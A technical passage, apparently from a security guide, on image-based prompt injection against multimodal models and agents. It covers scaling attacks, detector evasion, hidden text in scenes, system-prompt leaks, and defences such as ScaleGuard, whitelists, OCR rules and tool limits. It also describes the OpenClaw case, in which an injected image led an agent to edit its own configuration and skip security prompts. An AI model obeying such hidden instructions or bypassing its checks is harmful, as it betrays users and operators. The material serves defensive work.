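An attacker can also use the shrinking step to hide an adversarial perturbation. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) did this against classifiers that returned only a label in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*. Their attacks evaded four of five defences (the median filter and three detectors). Those defences had stopped attackers from hiding a complete picture, but a perturbation needs much smaller changes.

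### Detecting the attack

Operators can prevent these attacks without learning that someone is attempting them. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares ways to detect them. One method shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the upload. A harmless photo comes back blurred, while an attack image comes back as a different picture. Another method looks for peaks in the frequency spectrum. The altered pixels form a regular grid, which creates peaks at positions the defender can calculate from the image's sizes before and after shrinking.

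The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Whole picture replaced (%) | Small black square added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between actual and expected peaks | 100 | 81.0 |
| Strength of the spectrum at the expected peaks | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8 | 50.2 |
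| Comparison with a shrunk and enlarged copy | 98.5 | 49.7 |
| Comparison of small patches | 96.5 | 76.4 |

Attackers who knew about the frequency tests could evade them. Adding false peaks reduced the accuracy of the peak-distance test to 62% for replaced pictures, and 99% of the attacks still worked. The researchers argue that the comparison with an enlarged copy is harder to evade, because enlarging preserves whatever appeared in the small image. They did not test this with an adaptive attack.

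Whole-image comparisons were no better than chance at finding the small square, and a line of text in one corner is more like that square than like a replaced photograph. A detector for hidden instructions therefore needs to compare small regions or the text itself.

### Chameleon

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, December 2025) automates the search for images that work as attacks after shrinking. Its program adds a small random change to a large picture, sends it to the model and scores the result. The score rises if the attack succeeds and falls if the picture has changed too much or the model is unsure. The program then adjusts the change and tries again, for up to 50 rounds.

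Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a simple search that kept only improvements succeeded in 87 of 100 trials. A genetic algorithm, which combines the best candidates from a larger group, succeeded in 91. The abstract gives different figures, 84.5% for Chameleon and 32.1% for non-adaptive attacks, but Zeeshan and Satti don't describe any experiment that tested non-adaptive attacks.

Other details make the results hard to interpret. The researchers report that the simple search took an average of 23 rounds but only 12.5 calls to the model, although every round requires a reply. They call the changes imperceptible, yet the typical pixel changed by about 18 to 22 of the 255 levels, and they report no test with human viewers. They also don't report sending the same images without shrinking, so some of the successes may have come from ordinary perturbations that would have worked at any size.

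Chameleon used one model and 20 images, so it is weak evidence about how often scaling attacks succeed. Zeeshan and Satti suggest checking whether an image has the same meaning at several sizes, but they did not build such a check.

### Marks that disappear

Shrinking can also remove something that a person sees. In *Certified Interface Aliases* (September 2026), Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues constructed pairs of visibly different images that reach the model as identical data. In one pair, one image contains three marks and the other contains two. No model can count the marks correctly in both images except by chance.

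The method generalises the averaging example. Shrinking is a linear operation before the final rounding, so we can write it as a matrix *K*. If a pattern *v* satisfies *Kv* = 0, then

*K*(*x* + *v*) = *Kx* + *Kv* = *Kx*

and adding the pattern to image *x* changes nothing in the output. For averages of two pixels, (+50, −50) is such a pattern. For bicubic shrinking by a factor of two, the smallest one spans four neighbouring columns, with changes in the proportions 1, −3, 3 and −1.

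The pattern must consist of whole numbers and fit within the 255 steps that a pixel allows. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried rounding 72 approximate solutions, but each left about 1% of the output values different, so they worked with the software's exact integer weights instead.

They examined 20 configurations with bicubic shrinking and could build pairs for 17, all with whole-number shrinking factors. They proved that their method couldn't work for the other three, which had fractional factors. At a factor of 1.5, for example, the smallest suitable pattern would have to change a pixel value by more than five billion.

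The construction worked in practice on three open models:

| Model | What happens to the image | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Shrinks by a factor of two | 15 of 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shrinks by a factor of two | 10 of 10 |
| VisualPRM-8B | Becomes nine tiles and a thumbnail | 20 of 20 |

None of 147 control attempts produced an identical pair. Where the researchers measured the models' internal scores for an answer, both images in each pair received exactly the same score. Asking the model to look again or reason for longer can't help, because the mark is missing from its input.

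Area scaling protects against hidden pictures, but it can still let visible marks disappear. At the whole-number factors in the study, it is the same as Pillow's box filter, which allowed identical pairs at every factor the researchers could reconstruct.

Cakiroglu and colleagues designed the pairs to test models rather than attack them, and the practical risk is uncertain. An attacker could choose an image size that gives a whole-number factor, but ordinary uploads rarely do. Of 200 benchmark images that the researchers resized to suit the method, 48 yielded identical pairs, and only 8 of those had clearly legible marks. Still, a person might approve a document because they see a correction that the model never receives.

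### Where the check belongs

A text filter that inspects only the full-size upload will miss an instruction that appears after shrinking. If it inspects only the shrunk image, it can find the instruction but can't tell that a visible mark has disappeared. To catch both, an operator has to inspect the exact pixels that enter the model's encoder and compare them with the picture the user saw.

If a model receives several shrunk copies of an image, the check has to inspect all of them. VisualPRM-8B, for example, halves the size of its tiles but shrinks the thumbnail by a factor of six, so an instruction could be unreadable in the tiles but clear in the thumbnail.

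Shrinking changes the pixels of every image, so a comparison between the original and the small version should focus on what matters for the task, such as readable text. Text that appears only in the small version is suspicious, but text that disappears is more ambiguous, because shrinking a page also makes ordinary small print illegible.

### Letters hidden in a scene

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to hide text, called SISS. An image generator draws a detailed scene, such as foliage or woven fabric, whose light and dark areas form large letters. The texture distracts from the letters at full size, but shrinking the image removes the texture and makes the words easier to read. The method doesn't depend on which individual pixels the software copies.

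The researchers generated 5,000 candidate images at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank each to 64 by 64. They kept 3,269 whose text Qwen2.5-VL could recover from the small version but not from the large one. They then trained the generator further on successful images and repeated the process.

The final test used 300 new images, made from 30 instructions and 10 kinds of scene. Four commercial models described each image and listed any text they could see. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful if the target model recovered the instruction from the shrunk image but not from the original:

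| Size after shrinking | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75 |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68 |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85 |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60 |

At 64 by 64 pixels, the rates ranged from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus. They fell steeply at larger sizes, which considerably limits the threat. Anthropic's service, for example, wouldn't need to shrink a 512-pixel square. The attack is more relevant to systems that use tiny thumbnails.

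Success here means that the model read the instruction, not that it obeyed. Zhao and colleagues tested obedience separately by placing the images on web pages and letting two AI agents use them:

| Agent | Condition | Noticed the instruction (%) | Took a related harmful action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Baseline | 37.33 | 2.33 |
| | SISS | 67.67 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 12.67 | 1.67 |
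| | SISS | 30.33 | 3.67 |

If each rate covers all 300 cases, SISS led to five more harmful actions with Gemini and six more with GPT-4o. Such small differences could be due to chance. The agents clearly noticed more hidden text because of the images, but there is little evidence that the images could reliably control what the agents did.

### How ScaleGuard works

Zhao and colleagues then tested defences on a separate set of 100 images, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. The success rate was 67% with area scaling, a median filter or blurring, 68% with random masking, and 69% with JPEG compression followed by area scaling.

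These methods remove isolated pixels or fine patterns, but the hidden letters are large shapes, and averaging helps reveal them. This supports Trail of Bits' advice not to rely on a particular shrinking method, although area scaling is still useful against attacks that manipulate only the sampled pixels.

ScaleGuard, the defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, is a consistency test for text. It looks for text in the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, made by shrinking the image to three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) with each of three methods. If similar text appears in enough of the smaller versions but not in the 512-pixel version, ScaleGuard rejects the image.

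The researchers chose its thresholds using 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then tested it on others:

| Test | Attack images | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% (43) | 24.3% (17) | 0 of 70 |
| Attacker adapts once | 40 | 42.5% (17) | 15.0% (6) | 0 of 40 |

In the adaptive test, the attacker had access to the detector. The researchers collected eight successful attack images that had passed it and trained the generator on them. ScaleGuard then rejected 27.5% of the new attack images, down from 40%. But the new images worked less well even without any defence, so the final success rate was lower than before. This is encouraging, but one round of training on eight images is a mild test, and a persistent attacker could repeat the process many times.

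The success rates can't be compared directly with the 58.75% in the main experiment, because the images, the target model and the judge were different. The judge also counted partial recovery of the text as success. Under a stricter rule requiring an exact match, the success rate without ScaleGuard was only 15.7% in the first test, and ScaleGuard reduced it to 5.7%. In the adaptive test, it fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, or from seven images to three, and these numbers are too small to rule out chance.

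### False alarms and cost

A detector that rejects none of 70 clean images may still have a false positive rate above zero. At a true rate of 4%, a sample of 70 would contain no false alarms about 6% of the time. The sample of 40 is even less informative.

The clean images were also matched to the attack scenes, so they don't show how ScaleGuard would handle receipts, forms or screenshots. A model might misread blurred small print the same way in several versions of an image and produce text that isn't in the original. An operator would need to test this on real documents.

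ScaleGuard looks for text that appears when an image is shrunk, so its published rule wouldn't catch a mark that disappears. Reversing the rule would probably cause many false alarms on pages with small print.

ScaleGuard also takes time to read ten versions of every upload, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much. The ten versions may need only about twice as many image tokens as the large version alone. With patches of 28 by 28 pixels, the large version needs 361 tokens and the nine small ones need 402 in total, provided that the model receives them at their reduced size. But the model still has to produce ten transcripts. VALD avoids much of this kind of delay by running its slow stages only on suspicious images.

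An operator who controls the resizing could check fewer versions of the image. If the model receives only one shrunk image, the operator needs to read and compare the text in only that image and the upload. Testing many sizes and resizing methods makes more sense when the operator doesn't know what the model's provider will do to the image.

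## Whitelists and rules around the image: the specification check for chatbots

ScaleGuard looks for text that appears only when software shrinks an image, so it accepts an instruction that is readable at full size. Pixel tests have the same gap, because clear text looks normal in a document. An operator can close part of the gap by using knowledge of the application. For example, a chatbot that handles warranty claims for a furniture shop needs photos of furniture and can refuse almost everything else.

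### A specification for uploads

In 2024, Reshabh Sharma, Vinayak Gupta and Dan Grossman of the University of Washington proposed a specification check for chatbots in *Defending Language Models Against Image-Based Prompt Attacks via User-Provided Specifications*. The specification describes which images the application expects. One stage tests each upload against this specification, and another checks for injected instructions.

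The furniture shop might expect "photos of damaged furniture and delivery labels". These invented uploads show how the two stages divide the work:

| Upload | Matches the specification? | Contains an injected instruction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a broken chair | Yes | No | Accept |
| Screenshot of a page of commands | No | Yes | Reject |
| Holiday photo | No | No | Reject, although it is harmless |
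| Broken chair with a note to the model taped to it | Yes | Yes | Reject only if the injection stage recognises the note |
| Undamaged chair with a crack added by an AI tool | Yes | No | Accept, although the claim is false |

The specification stage can stop new attacks because it doesn't need to recognise them. It stops more when the specification is narrower. A general assistant that accepts any picture has nothing to compare uploads with, and a document reader has only a little more. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack images were ordinary document pages with one line added at the top. They would match any specification that allows documents, so the injection stage would have to catch all of them.

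If a multimodal model performs either stage, it also reads the attacker's text. The operator can limit the damage by giving this model no tools and accepting only "yes" or "no" as its answer, but the text might still cause it to answer "yes".

The same researchers built a related check for typed messages. *SPML* (Sharma, Gupta and Grossman, 2024) introduced a small programming language in which developers define what a chatbot is for. Software compares each message with the definition before the main model receives it, which also saves the cost of running the model on attacks. The researchers assembled 1,800 chatbot definitions and 20,000 user inputs, and report that SPML interpreted attack prompts better than GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA. This suggests that a definition helps a checker. But those models are now several generations old, and a checker for images must also identify what a picture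 shows before comparing it with the definition.

### Whitelists of sources, formats and files

A specification is a whitelist of content. Operators can also whitelist properties that are easier to test:

| Whitelist | What it admits | Harmless images it refuses | Attacks it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Anything from a listed sender, website or signing key | Images from strangers | Images from a hijacked account, or from a stranger who posts on a listed website |
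| Formats | Any PNG or JPEG file, for example | Files in other formats | Any attack saved as a PNG or JPEG |
| Exact hashes | Identical copies of approved files | An approved picture that someone has saved again | A malicious file that someone approved by mistake |
| Perceptual hashes | Pictures that look roughly like approved ones | New pictures | Small edits, and images engineered to match |

Whitelisting a source means trusting everyone who can publish through it. If an agent accepts all images from a company's Discord server, it accepts images from every member. In the OpenClaw attack, the malicious image came from an untrusted user in a channel that the owner had deliberately connected. A supplier's signature has a similar limit, because someone who takes over the supplier's system can sign anything.

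Format whitelists mainly protect the software that opens the file and don't restrict what the image shows. The program should identify the format from the file's first bytes, since anyone can rename a file to end in ".png". Limiting uploads to simple formats also excludes files with scripts, links or several pages, which different programs may display differently.

Exact hashes work for images that never change, such as a company's logos and blank forms, but not for receipts or screenshots, because each one is new.

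### How a small edit passes a perceptual hash

One common perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a greyscale grid nine cells wide and eight cells high. It compares each cell with its right-hand neighbour and records a 1 or a 0 depending on which is brighter. Eight comparisons in each of the eight rows make a 64-bit code. Two pictures count as similar if their codes differ in only a few bits.

Suppose a whitelist accepts up to 10 different bits. On the A4 scan of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, each row of the grid covers a strip 190 pixels high. A line of 12-point text is about 22 pixels high, so an attacker can easily fit it into one strip. If each cell is the average of its pixels, the line can change only the eight bits of that row, so the altered page will pass whatever text the line contains. A changed digit in an invoice total will often change no bits.

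An attacker can also make a completely different image match. The code depends only on which cells are brighter than their neighbours, and each cell averages about 22,700 pixels, so faint shading across a page of text can produce the required pattern while leaving the text readable. Using a cryptographic hash instead prevents this.

Perceptual hashes are more useful for finding copies of known attack images, but attackers can avoid a match by putting the same text on a new page, which would have a new hash. When Chen and colleagues moved injection texts that had worked on one page to other pages, with different user questions, the texts still succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

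### Rules on size and metadata

Heuristic rules describe conditions that any acceptable image should meet. To protect the decoder, they should limit an image's dimensions as well as its file size, because a small file can decode to a very large image. A plain white square of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, for example, makes a small PNG file but takes up 7.5 gigabytes when decoded. The program should read the dimensions from the file's header and refuse such an image before decoding it. Limits on dimensions also restrict attacks that depend on shrinking the image.

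Metadata is weak evidence of whether an image is adversarial, because websites remove camera details from legitimate photos and an attacker can write any details they like. But if an application copies a file name, caption or description into the model's prompt, an instruction in that field reaches the model as text. Removing the metadata and giving the file a neutral name prevents this.

Eric (2026), in *多模態注入* ("Multimodal injection"), used several such rules in a small experiment. A program checked that each file was in the right folder, began with the PNG signature and was no larger than 10 MiB, and it recorded the file's SHA-256 hash. The test images were versions of an event poster, two of which contained an instruction to the model, one in clear letters and one in faint ones. Both passed every check, as did the clean poster.

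Gemma 4, an open model from Google, did not follow the instruction in either version, with five attempts at each. It also did not follow the same instruction when it was typed as text. All 20 answers in the experiment included a code from the poster, which confirms that the images reached the model. The sample is far too small to show that the model is safe, since zero successes in five attempts is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 45%.

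### Rules on contrast and text size

A contrast rule looks for lettering that a person might overlook. Web designers measure contrast as

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white gives 21, and identical colours give 1. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines recommend at least 4.5 for text of normal size.

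Chen and colleagues varied the brightness of the background behind their injected line from black to nearly the colour of the page. The contrast ratios below assume white letters, and the other figures are the success rates of the tool-call attack:

| Background brightness (0–255) | Contrast ratio | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 47 | 47 | 85 |
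| 102 | 5.7 | 40 | 40 | 77 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| 178 | 2.1 | 0 | 13 | 82 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 0 | 7 | 82 |
| 238 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Faint text was already a weak attack on Claude and GPT-5.5, so a rule that rejects contrast ratios below 4.5 would still allow the versions that work best on these models. The rule would help more with Gemini, where an almost invisible line of text worked nearly as well as a clear one. Even there, it would only force attackers to make their text visible, which matters if a person looks at the image before the model acts on it.

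The pattern is the same for text size. When the injected line was 8 pixels high, it succeeded in 7% of cases on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5, but in 76% on Gemini. Both kinds of rule would also reject harmless documents, such as faded till receipts, forms with pale backgrounds and contracts with small print.

Position also had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues moved the line from the top of the page to the centre, the success rate fell to 18% on Claude and zero on GPT-5.5, but was still 63% on Gemini. An application that reads a fixed form could therefore extract the fields it needs and discard the rest of the page, including the top margin.

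### Rules on the text itself

Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the text from an image so that ordinary software can search it. The simplest rule rejects an image if its text contains suspicious phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. This causes false alarms because documents often contain instructions to their readers, such as to pay an invoice by a certain date or sign at the bottom of a form.

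It also misses attacks that don't look like orders. Earlier written injections mostly described what the model should do. Chen and colleagues instead supplied the beginning of the answer they wanted and asked the model to start with it, so that it could comply without abandoning the user's task. This raised the average success rate across six models from 8.7% to 31.7% before any refinement. Some of the texts they collected for reuse resembled form fields or notes about document processing.

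Searching the OCR output for the names of the application's internal tools is a narrower rule that might work better against tool-call attacks. The injected line usually has to give the tool's exact name and arguments, and ordinary invoices rarely contain such names. An attacker could describe the tool instead of naming it, but descriptions succeed less often, so this would probably weaken the attack. Chen and colleagues did not test such a rule.

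OCR software and the model may also read the same image differently. If the OCR software skips pale or unusual lettering that the model can read, the rule can't check that text.

Suppose a criminal takes over a supplier's email account and sends an invoice containing one line of instructions in clear black text. The source is on the whitelist, and the file is a PNG of normal size with perfect contrast. Because the page matches the specification and has no perturbed pixels, only a check that interprets the text could reject it.

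Such attacks can be very simple. Willison describes an early example with GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model that accepts images. The user asked the model to describe a white image that contained an instruction in black text to stop describing it and say hello, and the model said hello.

### Defences tested against Repeat-After-Me

Chen and colleagues also tried seven simple defences against their own attack. They reused images optimised for the undefended models and measured how often the attack still produced the exact tool call:

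| Defence | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt to treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt to call tools only if the user's message requires it | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| OCR text added, with suspected injections removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
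| The same, plus a warning about instructions found only in the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Full OCR text added between two warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

The results depend heavily on the model. Defensive prompts helped Claude and Gemini a lot but did little for GPT-5.5. Blurring the page by changing its resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemini. An operator who tested a defence on one model and then switched to another could lose most of the protection.

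Removing injections from the OCR text was less effective than one might expect, probably because the model still received the original image. For documents, an operator could give the model only the filtered text, without the image. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and it would lose the layout, signatures and pictures.

The attackers had not adapted their images to any of these defences, so the rates may be much higher for an attacker who knows about them. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive text attacks beat every combination of model and defence tested. They give no figures for how the defences affect ordinary questions.

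The setup may have favoured the attack because the image was part of the user's message, which models are trained to follow. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker if the application passes the image to the model as the output of a tool, but they did not test this.

### How rare attacks affect a good check

Suppose again that 100 of a million images are attacks. With a false positive rate of 1%, half the rate in the earlier example, a check that detects 90% of attacks catches 90 and raises 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, and a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need 84 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, about one harmless image in 11,000. None of the detectors covered so far has shown such a low rate on a realistic mix of photos, screenshots and documents.

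Refusing every flagged image would therefore block many harmless requests. The operator could instead let the model describe or transcribe a flagged image but have the application disable the model's tools for that request. Most of the 9,999 users with harmless images would then get what they asked for, and an injected tool call would have no effect.

### Combining two checks

Many operators will want to run several checks. Suppose check A detects 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and check B detects 70% with a false positive rate of 2%. The operator rejects an image if either check fires. If the two make their mistakes independently, an attack gets through only when both miss it:

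detection rate = 1 − (0.20 × 0.30) = 94%

false positive rate = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 2.98%

The operator could also reject an image only if both checks fire. For the same million images:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Check A alone | 80 | 9,999 |
| Reject if either check fires | 94 | 29,797 |
| Reject only if both fire | 56 | 200 |

Adding check B under the "either" rule catches 14 more attacks and almost triples the number of false alarms. Requiring both checks to fire nearly eliminates false alarms but lets 44 attacks through.

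The 94% figure assumes that A and B miss attacks independently of each other. Two OCR filters with similar phrase lists tend to miss the same attacks. If B misses everything that A misses, the detection rate stays at 80% and B adds only false alarms.

An attacker who optimises one image against both checks can reduce even that 80% detection rate to zero by sending only images that have passed A and B, while harmless users still face the false alarms. For example, if A looks for command-like phrases and B looks for faint lettering, a clearly legible line of text that imitates a form field could pass both.

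If the service reveals its verdicts, the attacker may not need to know how the checks work. If each random variant of an attack has a 6% chance of passing both checks, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is about 95%. The attacker can then send that image to any number of victims.

Limiting uploads per account makes this search slower. Successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds with 32 candidates each, or roughly 540 images. But attackers can search on a model they have access to and send only the result to the victim. Images optimised on Claude succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

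### A pipeline in order

The order of the checks matters because each processing step destroys evidence that an earlier check may need. Decoding discards the file's exact bytes, and resizing can destroy a watermark. A sensible order for an application that reads images and uses tools would be:

| Step | What it decides | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source and upload limits | Who may submit images, and how many | Refuse |
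| 2. Signature or hash of the original file | Whether the file matches a known signer's record or an approved copy | Treat the origin as unknown, or refuse if the application requires a match |
| 3. Format, file size and dimensions | Whether the decoder should open the file | Refuse |
| 4. Watermark in the full-size pixels | Whether a tamper seal is intact or a mark of origin is present | Depends on the mark |
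| 5. Resizing under the operator's control | Which pixels the model will receive | Refuse images that it can't process predictably |
| 6. Pixel and consistency detectors | Whether the image resembles known attacks or gives unstable answers | Disable tools |
| 7. Specification check | Whether the image belongs in this application | Ask for a different image |
| 8. OCR on the upload and the resized copy | Whether the text addresses the model or differs between the two | Disable tools |
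| 9. The model, with the image labelled as untrusted | What to answer or which action to propose | No separate response |
| 10. Application logic | Whether the task permits this action with these arguments | Block the action |
| 11. User confirmation | Whether the user wants the action | Cancel the action |

Few applications need every step. A public chatbot without tools gains little from requiring signatures, and a factory that uses its own cameras may not need a specification check. An agent that can spend money needs steps 10 and 11 regardless of its other defenses, because they still apply if every image check has failed.

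### Limits on tools and user confirmation

OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes security guidance, takes this approach in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what the system can access and do. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection still ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe.

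The guidance treats images as one of several routes for injection. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that, under the 2026 entry, the harmful input doesn't have to come from the user or be readable by a person. The 2025 version, reproduced in *OWASP LLM01*, already warned about instructions hidden in images and called for more research on defences specific to multimodal models.

OWASP's 2025 guidance, as summarised by SC Media, also described practical limits. The model should have narrowly restricted access to other systems, and ordinary application code should stand between the model and its tools. A person should have to approve high-risk actions.

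For example, an application that processes invoices can let the model prepare payments only to suppliers already in the company's records, and only up to a set amount. If an injected line names a new bank account, the code blocks the payment without recognising the attack. A whitelist of payees is also much easier to maintain than a whitelist of safe images, because a company knows whom it pays but can't predict what every invoice will look like.

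Confirmation helps only if the user sees the real action. The application should display the recipient and amount from the tool call itself, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary. It should also ask rarely, because someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

The OpenClaw attack shows what can go wrong if confirmation covers only the obviously dangerous step. The image first led the agent to add a sentence to a configuration file. When the attacker then asked the agent to run the malicious script, that sentence allowed the agent to skip the usual security prompts. An agent that reads public messages should therefore be unable to edit its own instructions, or need the owner's approval for each edit.

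Leaks need a different limit, because the model can reveal a secret in an ordinary answer without calling a tool. Chen and colleagues placed invented personal details in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and told the model not to disclose them. With their images, they extracted the chosen detail in 90% of cases from Claude Opus 4.7 and in 99% from both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safest remedy is to keep such details out of the model's input unless the task requires them. If it does, the application can search the answer for the protected values before sending it, though a model could still paraphrase them.

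Limits on tools can't correct false information in a permitted action. If someone changes the total on a genuine invoice from a known supplier, the payee is still on the list and the user may well approve the payment. The application would have to compare the amount with a purchase order or another record that the sender of the image can't change.
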